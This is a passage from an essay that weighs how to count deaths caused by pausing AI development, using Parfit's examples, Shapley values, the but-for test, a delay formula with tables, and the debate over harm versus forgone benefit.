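Greenland and Robins (1988) also warn, in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, that the number of extra cases in a population can be smaller than the number in which the exposure played a part. If smoking kills someone who would otherwise have died a few years later, a study that ends after both dates finds no extra death, even though smoking shortened that person's life. Statistics can't show how many such people there are without assumptions about how the disease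 works. A count of deaths from a delay in AI needs similar assumptions about who would have survived, and for how long.

### Parfit's miners and gunmen

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed shared causes in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The first mistake is to credit each person with a share of what a group achieves. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped by rising floodwater, and four people can save them all by standing on a platform that works the lift. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own, in which case a fifth person would take your place.

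If each rescuer is credited with an equal share of the lives saved, you would save 25 people at the mine and only ten elsewhere, so you should go to the mine. But the miners would have lived without you, and the other ten die if you don't help them, so going elsewhere is obviously better. Parfit concludes that people should ask what difference their own act makes.

The second mistake Parfit identifies is to consider only the effects of each individual act. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether the man died, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself.

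The two cases apply to different causes of delay. A chip shortage after a factory fire isn't anybody's act. If it would have delayed AI by the same two years as a pause, the pause does no harm, and there is no other wrongdoer to share responsibility with its supporters. Two governments that each ban the construction of data centres are more like the gunmen. Neither can excuse its ban by pointing to the other's, and if both lifted their bans, AI would come two years sooner.

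International agreements can work the opposite way. NPR reports that Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants a negotiated freeze with China. Suppose that a two-year freeze delays AI only if both countries take part, because otherwise one would overtake the other. If either government pulled out, there would be no delay, so the but-for test holds each responsible for the full two years, for a total of four. The Shapley value again assigns one year to each.

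The same happens with small developers. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, told NPR that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose the institute is the leading companies' only rival and can keep up its pace without them. If only the leaders stop for two years, AI comes six months late. AI comes two years late if the institute stops too, but isn't late at all if only the institute stops.

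| Who is responsible | Leading companies | The institute | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test, when all of them stop | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Shapley value | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2 |

If the leaders have already stopped, the institute would add a year and a half of delay, or 84 million deaths, by stopping as well, even though it is the weaker developer. This is the difference its decision would make, though it may seem unfair as a verdict on the institute. In practice, a follower might slow down without leaders to imitate, and its decision would then matter less.

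### Why shares are a poor guide to decisions

Shapley shares are reasonable for dividing a bill afterwards, when everyone has agreed on the total and on who should pay, but much worse for deciding what to do next. If a government is considering a two-year pause when a two-year chip shortage is certain, the pause would cause no extra delay, but its Shapley share would be one year, or 56 million deaths. A government that went by the share would make Parfit's first mistake and refuse a pause that would cause no deaths and might make AI safer.

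The shares also depend on how someone describes the causes. Suppose the chip shortage has two parts, a lack of memory chips and a lack of factories to package them, and each alone would have caused the same two-year delay. With three causes instead of two, the pause's share falls from 56 million deaths to 37 million, even though the pause itself hasn't changed. Opponents of the pause could raise its share again by treating the two shortages as one.

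Another objection is that the average gives equal weight to orders that couldn't have happened. If the shortage was under way before anyone proposed the pause, it seems odd to give half the weight to the order in which the pause came first. Other versions of the Shapley value weight the orders differently, but someone has to choose the weights, and people who disagree about the pause will disagree about the weights too.

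For a decision, it is better to apply the but-for test to each possible baseline and weight the results by probability, as with the patient whose cure came late. If there is a 60% chance of a chip shortage that covers the same two years as a pause, and otherwise no shortage, the pause delays AI by 0.8 years on average. It causes no deaths if the shortage happens and about 112 million if it doesn't, which gives about 45 million expected deaths. A government that could lift the pause as soon as chips became plentiful would cause fewer expected deaths.

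Governments that can act together should also calculate how many people they would save by doing so. If two bans overlap, each government may correctly find that lifting only its own would save nobody, even though lifting both would save 112 million people.

### How long a pause delays AI

Even when a pause is the only brake, a two-year pause needn't delay AI by two years. Developers may catch up afterwards, or they may have lost money and staff and never get back to their old speed. Let P be the length of the pause and R the number of years of normal progress that AI still needed when it began. Let s be the share of normal progress that continues during the pause, and v the speed afterwards compared with the speed before. Then, if AI still needs work when the pause ends,

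delay = P + (R − s × P)/v − R.

The table applies this to a two-year pause that starts when AI is five years away.

| What happens | Delay to AI (years) | Deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| All work stops, then resumes at the old speed | 2.0 | 112 |
| 40% of normal progress continues during the pause | 1.2 | 67 |
| Developers work 25% faster afterwards | 1.0 | 56 |
| Developers work 10% slower afterwards | 2.6 | 143 |
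| 40% continues, and developers work 10% slower afterwards | 1.7 | 93 |

A change of speed matters more if AI is further off. If AI were 20 years away, a 10% slowdown after the pause would lengthen the delay to 4.2 years.

Whether developers catch up depends on where progress comes from. If chips keep improving during the pause, AI could leap forward when it ends, as Bostrom fears. He calls this an overhang. One reader of Bostrom's paper objects that such a pause has failed, since a successful one would also stop work on chips and algorithms and last until people agreed that AI was safe. If that is right, developers would do little catching up, but nobody could predict how long the delay would last.

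If progress instead comes mainly from AI that helps to build the next AI, a one-year pause delays all later progress by a year, because the AI is no better at research at the end of the pause than it was at the start. Amodei says this kind of progress has driven the rapid advances since about the summer of 2026. His evidence is a reason to expect less catching up than in the past, although better chips would still make up some of the lost time.

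People who oppose a pause because of the overhang should accept a smaller estimate of the deaths it would cause, because a pause that developers make up within months can't also delay every cure by its full length. Supporters of a pause face the same tradeoff. If catching up halves the delay, it halves the deaths, but it may also use up the time safety researchers were supposed to gain.

There is less evidence about lost investment. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2025) estimated what would happen if the FDA took nine months longer to review each new drug. Nine months' worth of approvals would move from the first year into the next, a shift that would happen only once. But longer reviews would also make drugs more expensive to develop, so companies would abandon some of them. The number of new drugs would gradually fall by 2%, or about one a year, with the full effect in the second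 decade. This estimate is for a permanent rule change. A single pause in AI might deter investors less, although investors who had seen one pause might expect another.

A pause could also leave fewer companies developing advanced AI. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told NPR that when the leaders control a market, smaller rivals can only sell themselves or close. Nick Frosst, a founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a privately agreed slowdown would favour the few laboratories that already have the most computing power, money and customers. Both have a point about competition, but the effect on when advanced AI arrives is unclear. The leaders might work less hard with fewer competitors, or they might progress faster by acquiring their rivals' chips and researchers.

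Amodei avoids some of these problems by asking for an extra year or two instead of a ban of a fixed length. The extra time is already a delay to AI, so it doesn't need to be converted into one, but finding a policy that produces it is difficult.

### Harm or forgone benefit

People who agree on how many people would have lived without a delay may still disagree about whether the delay harmed those people. Two readers argued about this in the LessWrong comments on Bostrom's paper. One wrote that a pause would do grave harm to billions of people by delaying medical progress. The other replied that late progress is only a "forgone benefit".

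The opponent of a pause answered that if he had cancer and someone stopped a cure from being developed in time to save him, he would say that they had harmed him, because he would be dead whatever they called it.

His critic didn't deny that he would have lost his life, but blamed the disease. People sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before she would have found the cure, or an official who turned down her grant application. The critic also thought that the word "harm" puts an unfair burden on supporters of regulation, because a policy that harms people needs a stronger justification than one that fails to help them. The critic noted that Bostrom writes of the "cost" of delay instead.

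The opponent of a pause said that a government that forbids companies to develop AI is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating than a scientist who retires. The gunman prevents help that somebody else was willing to give, while the scientist only declines to help. The critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient, but didn't think force made the difference. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, without using any force. And someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people who might have benefited from her discoveries, because they have no right to her work.

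The gunman is the better comparison for a ban, since a ban stops people who want to go ahead. But the surgeon's treatment already exists, while the people who would die because of a pause have no treatment waiting for them. The surgeon also puts nobody else at risk. If the operation had a fair chance of killing everyone in the hospital, even the patient's family would see stopping it very differently. The opponent of a pause accepted that his case depends largely on the risk being low.

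Lawsuits are an unreliable test in any case. NPR reports that four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. The customers complain partly that their paid subscriptions will improve more slowly, which is a clear example of a forgone benefit. They can sue because American law forbids certain agreements between competitors, so we would learn little about the morality of a pause if they won.

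Whether a pause causes deaths or only fails to prevent them can change the conclusion for anyone who thinks causing a death is worse. Suppose it is twice as bad. If only the deaths from a pause count double, each year of delay has to lower the risk of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points to break even, instead of the 0.75 points in the napkin calculation. But a company whose AI kills everyone has certainly caused those deaths, and if both kinds of death count double, the break-even returns to 0.75 points. If the critic is right that a pause only forgoes a benefit, only the deaths from AI count double, and the break-even falls to about 0.4 points.
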